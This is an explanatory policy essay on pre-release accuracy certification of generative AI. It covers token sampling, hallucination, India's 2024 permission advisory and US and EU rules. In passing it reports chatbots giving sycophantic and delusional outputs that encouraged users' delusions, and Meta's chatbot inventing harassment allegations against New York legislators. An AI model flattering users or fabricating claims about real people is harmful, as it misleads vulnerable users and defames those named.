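# Can Generative AI Models Be Certified as Accurate Before Release?

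## What an accuracy certificate would have to cover

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or sound on request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known products. Accuracy certification would be a formal finding, before a model's release, that its outputs meet a stated standard of factual correctness. Some governments and legislators have asked for approval, testing or proof of reliability before the public may use a model, which is close to certification. Such a rule can cover only certain uses, such as medical advice, or it can be a blanket mandate that applies to every generative model regardless of use.

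Demand for accuracy certificates arises because people have begun to use these models as reference works. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about four in ten use them to look up information. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which people can see without choosing to use a chatbot.

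Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 57% say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026). The figure covers only errors that people noticed, or thought they noticed, so it is a poor guide to how often the models are wrong. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trust chatbot news, against 17% of everyone else. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about sources, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original, so by their own account more than half of the users do not routinely check it.

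A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It is as fluent as a true statement, so readers cannot tell the two apart by style.

### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training software compares each prediction with the real token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the model into an assistant. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a system that gives the most plausible continuation of a prompt. That continuation is very often true, because the training text is full of true sentences and developers reward correct answers. But it can be false, and no step in the basic procedure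 checks the finished sentence against the facts.

To answer a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token by weighted chance, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one. If *s* is a token's score, its probability is

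$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. Take an invented case. A model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and only two tokens are in the running: "Canberra" with a score of 3 and "Sydney" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "Canberra" 73% of the time and "Sydney" 27% of the time. At 0.5 the split is 88 to 12. At zero, by convention, the software always takes the highest score, and the answer is "Canberra" every time. Had training left "Sydney" with the higher score, the same setting would have given the wrong answer every time. Turning down the randomness makes a model more consistent, which is a different thing from making it more accurate.

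Some variation remains even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, describes a trial in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They differed because of how computing hardware handles requests in batches. When the engineers switched to software whose results did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. Settings that enforce this repeatability slow a system down by roughly a third, and hosted commercial services do not guarantee it. When two candidate words have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical change can reverse their order, and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that one such reversal can change the rest of the response.

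Ordinary settings produce far more variety. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two small, older models. At temperature zero, distinct outputs appeared in about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for the other; at 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Much of this variation is harmless rewording. For example, the economics-exam experiment *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) sent one problem twice to DeepSeek's R1, which ignores the temperature setting, and got the same correct answer by two derivations that differed token by token.

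A certifier therefore has to estimate a model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and one trial is weak evidence of that chance. Some users need more than a good chance. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper in favour of a different kind of model, argues that an insurer's reserve estimate or a bank's capital allocation has to come out the same tomorrow, in a form that an outsider can reconstruct. Repeatability is a fair requirement for those uses, but a perfectly repeatable system can still be wrong.

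The answers the public sees also depend on more than the model. The company that runs a chatbot places its own instructions ahead of the user's question, and these can tell the model to be brief, avoid certain subjects or admit doubt. Many products search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt, so the answer depends partly on the quality of those pages. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches off its AI summaries for some queries about breaking news and displays original reporting instead. Developers also keep replacing the model. A user who asks the same product the same question in March and in June may get answers from different models, with different instructions and search results.

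### Five demands that are easy to confuse

Calls for "reliable AI" combine at least five separate demands: a warning label, a duty to test, publication of the results, certification by an outsider, and government permission.

From a warning label, readers learn that an answer may be wrong, but not how often or on which subjects, and they have to do the checking themselves. A model's accuracy also doesn't affect how long it can carry the label.

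Under a duty to test, the developer must measure something. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* gives the usual definition of testing, the determination of one or more characteristics by a specified procedure, and there is no pass or fail in it. A developer who measured an error rate of 30% would have met the duty as fully as one who measured 1%. (The error rate is the share of answers, or of separate claims within them, that a judge marks wrong on a stated set of prompts.)

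Publication lets other people see the results, compare models and challenge the method. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works largely on this principle and doesn't require approval before release, though it addresses serious risk rather than factual error. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

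The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, defines attestation as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that an object meets specified requirements. Certification is attestation by a third party, according to Gaia-X's *Certification*, while a statement issued by the supplier is a declaration. Certifying a model as accurate therefore requires specified requirements, and an outsider who only runs tests and reports the scores has not certified it. Under the standard, the statement carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, so a user harmed by relying on a certified model would need some other law to recover anything.

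Government permission differs in kind from all of these. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a licence as authorising an activity that the law otherwise prohibits. For AI models, this would mean pre-release approval, which India's government briefly sought in March 2024. Guha and colleagues contrast licensing with registration, where a firm files its details and carries on, but they concede that the distinction is not always clear. American pesticide "registration", for example, involves a full review of costs and benefits and works as a licence. Permission need not depend on accuracy or on any test, and a government can test models without claiming the power to block their release. The Hoover Institution describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which AI companies may share models with federal evaluators, and which expressly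 rules out being read as mandatory licensing.

Real proposals combine these demands. The draft law that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, put to US lawmakers in October 2026 would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Testing and publication are two of the five demands. Independent evaluation would amount to certification only if the evaluator applied a standard and issued a finding on whether the model met it.

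### Model, product or single answer

A certificate must also specify what it certifies. A general-purpose model is hard to certify because it has no particular job, even though certifying the model itself looks most efficient, since one model can underlie thousands of products. Guha and colleagues point out that pre-market standards work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common road accidents. They add that researchers call these models "taskless" and that their makers do not know the full range of uses when they create them. An open-ended generator, meaning a model that accepts any prompt and can produce any output of its kind, therefore gives the certifier no obvious use to imitate in a test.

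The product is closer than the model to what people use. A legal research tool or a tutoring app has a purpose, a set of instructions and often a fixed collection of documents, so a tester can check whether it does its job. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this approach for the systems it classes as high-risk, which must go through a conformity assessment (a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements) before they reach the market. But there are many more products than models to assess, each changes on its own schedule, and approving one shows little about another built on the same model.

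A certificate can also cover a single output. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) proposes giving each AI-written exam question its own certificate and a record for auditors. This suits material that someone will reuse many times, because a person has time to check it before use. A chatbot's reply reaches one reader seconds after the software produces it, which leaves no time for a check, and nobody may ever see those exact words again.

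Buyers sometimes mistake a fourth kind of certificate for one of these. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor certifies how a company manages its AI work, but a well-run company can still sell an inaccurate chatbot. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that this certificate does not establish that any individual system complies with the AI Act. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) accordingly proposes pairing a certificate for the management system with one for the product.

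### Accuracy and catastrophic misuse

The recent debate about blocking models before release is mostly about danger rather than factual error. A US Senate draft bill would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's proposal would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). A chatbot that got half its history dates wrong would fall far below both of Anthropic's thresholds.

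Ensuring accuracy and preventing misuse can even conflict, because correct instructions are more useful than invented ones to someone who wants to make a pathogen. Guha and colleagues mention in passing that a convincing answer may still be false, in their discussion of a widely reported exercise in which students questioned chatbots about pandemic agents. In that setting, hallucination offers some protection, which a developer reduces by improving the model's knowledge of biology. Testing for misuse also means looking for the worst output a determined person can extract, even once, whereas testing for accuracy means measuring how often ordinary questions get wrong answers.

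There is some overlap where a model's output controls equipment or guides treatment, because a false statement there can kill. Dai and colleagues cite the argument that generative AI should stay out of weapons control until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations. But a rule for those settings would cover only particular uses, so it would not require anyone to certify the same model's book summaries.

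### What a workable mandate needs

Guha and colleagues call a rule technically feasible if engineers have agreed methods for doing what it requires, and institutionally feasible if government has the capacity to run it. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, poses four practical questions for any such scheme: how the thing should perform, how we know that it does, who vouches for it, and what assurance there is that it will still perform that way next week. For a compulsory accuracy certificate, these questions lead to six conditions.

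1. A definition of accuracy. It has to settle what counts as a correct answer, including for disputed questions, for fiction, and for abstention, where a model replies that it does not know.
2. A test whose results carry over to real use, although nobody can list the prompts that users will send.
3. A pass mark. If some errors are unavoidable, the regulator must choose how many to tolerate, and decide whether one figure can serve both a party game and a question about drug doses.
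4. A tester with the skill, the access and the independence to do the work. Writing in 2024, Guha and colleagues found no US agency well placed or funded to audit AI, and they regard the independence of private auditors as notoriously hard to secure.
5. Legal authority to refuse a release. Merkel's questions leave this out, since a good deal of conformity assessment is voluntary. A mandate needs a statute, some reach over foreign developers and over models that anyone can download, and an answer to the objection that the state is restraining speech before publication.
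6. A way to handle change. Developers update models often, and an update can alter behaviour enough to make an earlier test result obsolete, so the rule must specify when a developer has to apply again. Setting that threshold low has a cost of its own, because many updates exist to correct errors, and while a corrected version waits for approval the public goes on using the faulty one.

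## India's March 2024 permission rule and its replacement

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told internet companies to get the government's permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users. It dropped the demand two weeks later. In the meantime, founders, lawyers and ministers argued over what the rule meant. Anyone drafting an accuracy mandate would have to answer most of the questions they raised.

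### From deepfakes to a chatbot's answer

The ministry used India's existing rules for intermediaries, which are companies that store or carry other people's content, such as social networks, search engines and web hosts. The Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. This protection, called safe harbour, depends on duties of care in the IT Rules of 2021. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reproduces Rule 3(1)(b), which requires reasonable efforts to keep certain content off a service. This content includes obscenity, impersonation, and misinformation that someone communicates "knowingly and intentionally", a phrase that fits deliberate lying better than a program's mistakes.

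Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, brought AI under this system. On 26 December 2023 the ministry issued an advisory on AI-made misinformation, telling all intermediaries to make clear to their users what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits, according to FinTech BizNews' *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* (2023).

Two months later, the dispute shifted from what users post to what a model writes. A user of X shared Gemini's answers to questions about whether various leaders were fascists. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* recounts that Google's chatbot said Prime Minister Narendra Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". It attributed the accusations to his party's Hindu nationalism, a crackdown on dissent and violence against religious minorities. Scroll reported that Gemini called the question complex and contested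 when asked about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and recommended a Google search when asked about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said the answer on Modi broke Rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code. Google responded that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied that this did not exempt a platform from the law.

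An accuracy test would have been a poor way to assess this answer. The answer's first sentence reports an accusation, and is true if some experts have made it. Much of the complaint was about unequal treatment of different leaders, which an examiner marking one answer at a time would miss. Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert quoted by Scroll, added that a language model can give opposite answers to the same prompt at different times. Within weeks, Google responded by restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer in India and elsewhere.

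### The advisory of 1 March

MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) addresses "all intermediaries / platforms". Under its central clause, companies could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software and algorithms to users in India only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", and only after labelling the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output. Companies also had to prevent unlawful content, bias and threats to the electoral process, and put permanent identifiers in synthetic material that could serve as misinformation. They had to comply immediately and report what they had done within 15 days.

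The text does not define "unreliable", name a test, set a pass mark or say which official would decide. It sets no deadline for the government to answer an application and no route of appeal for a company that is refused. A developer who updated a model every few weeks could not have known how long a permission lasted. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could show a model to be adequately tested, and that nobody had told applicants what information to submit. A commentary on Mondaq mentions a proposal that developers might have to give a demonstration or run a stress test.

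Read literally, the clause covered every language model, because no AI platform can guarantee that its technology is fully reliable, especially on facts. IPRMENTLAW (2024) makes this point about the similar wording in the revised advisory, and Google had just admitted it about Gemini. The clause also governed the use and availability of models, so it applied to chatbots that Indians were already using as well as new releases. Even a model with permission had to carry a notice of its "inherent" fallibility, so the government would have been allowing some unreliable models onto the market.

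"Under-testing" could also be read more narrowly, as covering only products that their makers still call experimental. Under that reading, a company could have avoided the rule by removing the word "beta" and not disclosing errors, while companies that were open about their products' flaws would have had to ask for permission.

### Which companies had to ask

Founders objected at once. According to Inc42, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", and Pratik Desai of Kissan AI, which advises farmers, found it demotivating. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, quotes the complaint that the advisory "kills startups", since only very large companies could pay for the testing and approval process. Deccan Herald (2024) reported that others asked who would approve the models and whether any approval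 system could keep up with the technology.

On 4 March two ministers narrowed the rule without changing its text. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only "significant platforms" needed permission and that start-ups did not. Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior IT minister, said the advisory applied to social media platforms and exempted those working in healthcare and agriculture. The IT Rules define a "significant social media intermediary", which according to Tripathy is one with five million registered users in India, but neither the Rules nor the IT Act defines "platform".

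These exemptions depended on a company's size and sector, not on how much harm an error could do. Under the ministers' version, a small company's health chatbot that invented drug doses would not have needed permission, while a social network's tool for writing birthday greetings might have.

Vaishnaw said that some companies had apologised for not testing a model enough, which he called "not right." He argued that platforms had to take responsibility for what they were doing, and that testing mattered for the safety of citizens and of democracy. India was then weeks from a general election with almost a billion voters. His argument is strong against a company that earns money from a product and answers every complaint with a disclaimer. It supports a duty to test, or liability for harm, but a government can impose either without deciding which models may be released.

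Chandrasekhar offered a different defence in posts that The Wire (2024) reproduced. He wrote that seeking permission, labelling a product and getting users' consent were an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Sinha raises two questions that are not answered in either advisory: which law would let the government shield a platform that had broken the law, and, if permission brought protection, why start-ups should go without it.

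### What changed on 15 March

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. The new text kept most of the old one and went further in places.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Required for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Not required |
| Warning to users | Label on fallible output; a consent pop-up is optional | Same label; a pop-up or an equivalent is optional |
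| Status report | Due within 15 days | Not required |
| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | All intermediaries and platforms |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | Also content that breaks any other law in force |
| Identifiers in synthetic content | Must help to trace the service, the user or the first creator | Must also help to trace whoever alters the content later |

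Neither version includes the ministers' exemptions. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a commentary by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, notes that the ministry added none of them to the revised text, which is still formally addressed to every intermediary. Inc42 reported that in practice the communication went to eight large services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Microsoft. The Indian model developers Sarvam AI and Krutrim did not receive it.

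The revised advisory also widened the labelling clause. As quoted by Deccan Herald, it covers "under-tested" models and "further development on such models", so a company that adapts someone else's model must also attach the warning. "Unreliable" was still undefined, which JSA, another law firm, says in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) makes compliance difficult. The missing definition matters much less for a label than for a permission, because a cautious company can easily put a warning on everything it offers. Under the first version, it could not have known whether its product was allowed on the market. IPRMENTLAW also could not tell whether the line of small print that ChatGPT already displayed would count as equivalent to a pop-up.

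The government thus replaced the approval requirement with a warning requirement, similar to one proposed in a New York bill. Observers interpreted the episode differently. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) described a government that could correct itself quickly and was wary of stifling a young industry. Sinha, writing before the reversal, compared the advisory to a 2015 draft encryption policy that the government withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer's drafting.

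### The legal force of an advisory

The first advisory probably could not have forced anyone to seek permission. Sinha notes that it cites no provision empowering the ministry to demand prior approval, and that advisories in India explain existing law and have no statutory force. Tripathy notes that the advisory refers amply to Rule 3, which the government made under section 87 of the IT Act, but thinks a licensing scheme arguably goes beyond what the Act authorises. The IT Rules let the ministry issue guidance to publishers, but in *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), JSA doubts that this power extends to governing AI. A licence, as Guha and colleagues use the term, lifts a prohibition, and the advisory cited no law that prohibited the release of an unreliable model. India's film certificates, by contrast, are based on an Act of Parliament.

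The advisory's threat of prosecution is also limited to breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules, so a company that obeyed both but never applied for permission would have committed no offence that the text identifies. Vaishnaw said the advisory was not a "regulatory framework".

Large platforms still had reason to follow the revised advisory. Tripathy argues that much of it restates duties under Rule 3, so a company that ignored it might break the rule itself and become liable for content on its service. The rule's own legal standing was uncertain, since 17 petitions against the 2021 Rules were before Indian courts when Sinha wrote. It is also debatable whether a chatbot is an intermediary, because the Act's definition covers those who handle content on behalf of someone else, and a chatbot composes its replies. Tripathy still treats ChatGPT as an intermediary, and expects the duties to reach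 other developers through contracts, as the platforms that use their models ask for audits, warranties and indemnities.

### India's course since 2024

India did not revive the permission clause in the next two years. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, and the government held that AI did not yet need a law covering all sectors.

Its binding rules dealt with synthetic content instead. On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended the IT Rules to require labels on such content. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) then corrected the notification's references to criminal law. The labels show viewers that software made a video, but they don't help anyone judge whether a chatbot's answer is true, and a genuine photograph with a false caption needs no label. The government also cut platforms' deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three,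 according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Both measures apply to individual items of content, and neither requires anyone to assess a model before release.

A March 2026 draft bears more directly on the events of 2024. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) sought views on changes to strengthen compliance with the ministry's advisories. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no rule had previously tied safe harbour to obeying advisories, and platforms could contest or delay without consequence. Under the draft, a platform that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour. The Global Network Initiative objected that this would give administrative preferences the force of lawful orders and encourage platforms to remove too much content.

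If such a rule had existed in March 2024, the permission clause would have been much harder to ignore, though it might still have failed in court. The draft requires the ministry's directions to be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules, and JSA (2026) advises that a direction that overreaches would be open to constitutional challenge. Challengers could therefore still raise Tripathy's objection that the Act contains no power to license AI.

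By late 2026 the government had changed its mind about legislation. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focusing on safety and deepfakes (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). He repeated that technology companies must carry much of the responsibility for preventing harm (Free Press Journal, *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

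A check before release may be part of it. In mid-November Akila News (2026), a Gujarati newspaper, relayed a report that the government was considering compulsory safety testing of advanced models before the public could use them, with about 60 days for comment. Unlike the 2024 clause, the reported plan would cover only very powerful models and would test them for danger, not for ordinary factual errors. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that on 6 December the ministry attributed the paper's delay to developments in advanced AI models.

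## What bills and laws elsewhere ask for

India's permission clause was unusual because it made release depend on reliability. In the United States, measures on accuracy would not stop a model's release. Only the bills on catastrophic danger could do that. The European Union makes accuracy a condition of sale only for certain uses. China tests generative services before release against a list of content risks.

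Many of the American measures apply only to frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Legislators often identify these by how much computation was used to train them. The main laws and proposals compare as follows.

| Measure and status | What the company must show | To whom | For which models | Before what event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York A3411 (vetoed) | A notice that outputs may be inaccurate | Users | All generative systems | None; the notice stays on the interface |
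| EU AI Act, Article 15 (not yet applicable) | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, with declared metrics | Customers and regulators, sometimes an outside assessor | High-risk systems | Sale or first use in the EU |
| Attorneys general's letter (a request) | Tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs | Outside auditors and the public | Models of 13 companies | Release |
| US procurement policy (in force) | Documents, and a commitment to truthful answers | The agency that is buying | Language models that agencies buy | A federal contract |
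| California SB 53 (in force) | A report that includes assessments of catastrophic risk | The public | Frontier models | Release or modification |
| CLEAR Act (bill) | A summary of the copyrighted works in the training data | The Register of Copyrights | New generative models | Public release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Grounds for a licence, after independent evaluation | A new federal regulator | The most advanced models | Release |
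| SAFE AI Act (draft) | That the model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators | Frontier models | Internal use or release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (bill) | Results of independent safety evaluation | A new federal regulator | Frontier models | No licence needed, but the government can block a dangerous model |

### New York's accuracy warning

New York's bill A3411 asked only for a warning, which is far less than certification, and the governor still vetoed it.

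In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York state legislators. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two of the accused, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced a bill in response. The January 2025 text, *Senate Bill S934* (New York State Senate, 2025), covered any AI system whose main function is to generate content. It would have required the system's owner or operator to display a warning that consistently reminded users that the outputs "may be inaccurate and/or inappropriate".

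The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes in *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026) that legislators narrowed this text before passing it, dropping the word "inappropriate" and the duty to keep reminding the user. The final 30-line bill required a clear and conspicuous notice on the system's interface that outputs may be inaccurate, but did not define "clear and conspicuous". It appears to have covered tools that companies use internally as well as public chatbots.

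A company that failed to display the notice would have owed $1,000 per violation, with each user who did not get it counting as a separate violation. Leaving the notice off for a million users could have cost $1 billion. Troutman Pepper Locke puts the penalty in the original bill at $25,000, but the Senate text of January 2025 has no penalty clause.

The legislature passed A3411 almost unanimously on 9 March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill took an inflexible approach to all generative systems regardless of context. It would have applied to artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact, and she thought it might conflict with federal protections for free speech. Campbell reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against the bill on constitutional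 grounds. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied Hochul on it.

Hochul's point about context is good, because a notice that a fantasy illustration "may be inaccurate" gives the viewer no useful information. Her constitutional worry is harder to assess. Another New York law, passed in 2025, requires companies to display a sentence telling customers that an algorithm set a price using their personal data. A federal district court upheld that law, and an appeal was pending when A3411 passed. But the pricing sentence is specific and true wherever the law requires it, while the AI notice would have appeared even beside poems and cartoons.

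Both of her objections are stronger against a rule that every model be accurate. An examiner would have to decide what it means for a song to be accurate, and a model that failed would stay off the market.

The bill would probably have had little practical effect. ChatGPT already displays such a notice, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type. A notice would also not have protected the accused legislators, because the same notice would have appeared beside every true answer about them. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027. Limiting the notice to products that answer factual questions would address much of the governor's objection.

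### Accuracy for high-risk uses in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

The Act does not set a number for "appropriate" accuracy. Its preamble ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This avoids setting one error rate for both an exam-marking tool and a medical scanner, but it also leaves the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, considerable room to choose a flattering metric. If 50 of 1,000 job applicants were suitable, a screening tool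 that rejected everyone would be right about 950 of them and could claim to be 95% accurate. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the tool was useless. Publishing the metric at least lets a careful buyer ask how many suitable applicants the tool found.

High-risk systems are either AI for listed uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and some police work, or AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices and some machinery. For most of the listed uses, providers assess conformity themselves, so the "certificate" is usually the provider's own declaration. The declaration is still legally required before sale, and authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that does not comply.

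Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose for which its provider offers it, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about a job application. If another company turns the same model into a recruitment tool, that company takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their models and, for the most powerful ones, assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties do not include reaching a stated level of factual accuracy.

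The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then nobody will know how strictly the authorities interpret "appropriate".

### Delusional outputs and truth-seeking purchases

In December 2025, dozens of US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users to please them. The attorneys general were worried about chatbots that had encouraged users' delusions or assured users that they were not delusional, and they cited suicides and a murder.

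They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before public release and to notify users exposed to harmful outputs. They also wanted outside auditors, including academics and civil society groups, to be free to evaluate systems before release and publish the findings without the company's approval.

This is the American measure closest to accuracy certification, since it combines a test before release, outside examiners and a concern with false beliefs. But it has no pass mark, and an auditor who found a problem could publish it but not stop the release. The test would also differ from an ordinary test of facts, because a chatbot may answer isolated questions about physics correctly and still, after a week of conversation, agree that its user has overturned relativity. The attorneys general were not concerned with errors such as a wrong date for a battle.

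The letter's signatories already enforce consumer protection laws, so a company that ignored it risked an investigation even though the letter made no new law. Large platforms in India similarly risked trouble if they ignored an advisory.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order's examples of failure include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

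The White House budget office turned these principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies must write the principles into contracts and obtain documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits. They must also give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. A vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

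These rules set no maximum error rate, and an agency can satisfy them largely by collecting documents. But their definition of truthfulness is more useful than anything in India's advisory, because it covers only prompts for facts or analysis and credits a model for expressing uncertainty. Purchasing rules also avoid some of the problems of a mandate, because an agency knows roughly what it wants a model for, and everyone else can still use a model it rejects.

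### Filings before release

Some American rules require developers to file or publish information before release but don't make them wait for approval. California's SB 53 is the main example in force. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. The report covers the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

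An accuracy rule could borrow parts of this law. A statement of intended uses would give testers something to test a model against, and the law's requirement of a new report for a modified model would cover updates.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That argument is weaker for accuracy, because most users would never look at a company's error rates even if it published them every month.

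The CLEAR Act, a bipartisan bill from February 2026, has a wider scope than the frontier laws and would cover nearly all new generative models. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would have to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights that includes a detailed summary of the copyrighted works used to build it (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). This is practical because the developer describes what it has already done, while an accuracy certificate would have to predict how the model will answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

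### Federal bills that could block a release

Three bills before the US Congress at the start of December 2026 went much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would control dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, but none would make release depend on accuracy.

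Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that amounts to full licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would evaluate it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. In his announcement of 3 December, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff said the bill targets the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

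The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also require developers to limit how fast their models gain new capabilities and to maintain meaningful human oversight of model development. Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

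The draft's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says developers should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. The risks Jacobs lists in the same announcement are to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, so Maloy does not appear to be calling for accuracy testing. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability might cover more than catastrophes, depending on how the final text defines an action.

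Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three classes of developer in the original July 2026 version, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and an annual independent audit. "Very large" developers would face closer checks.

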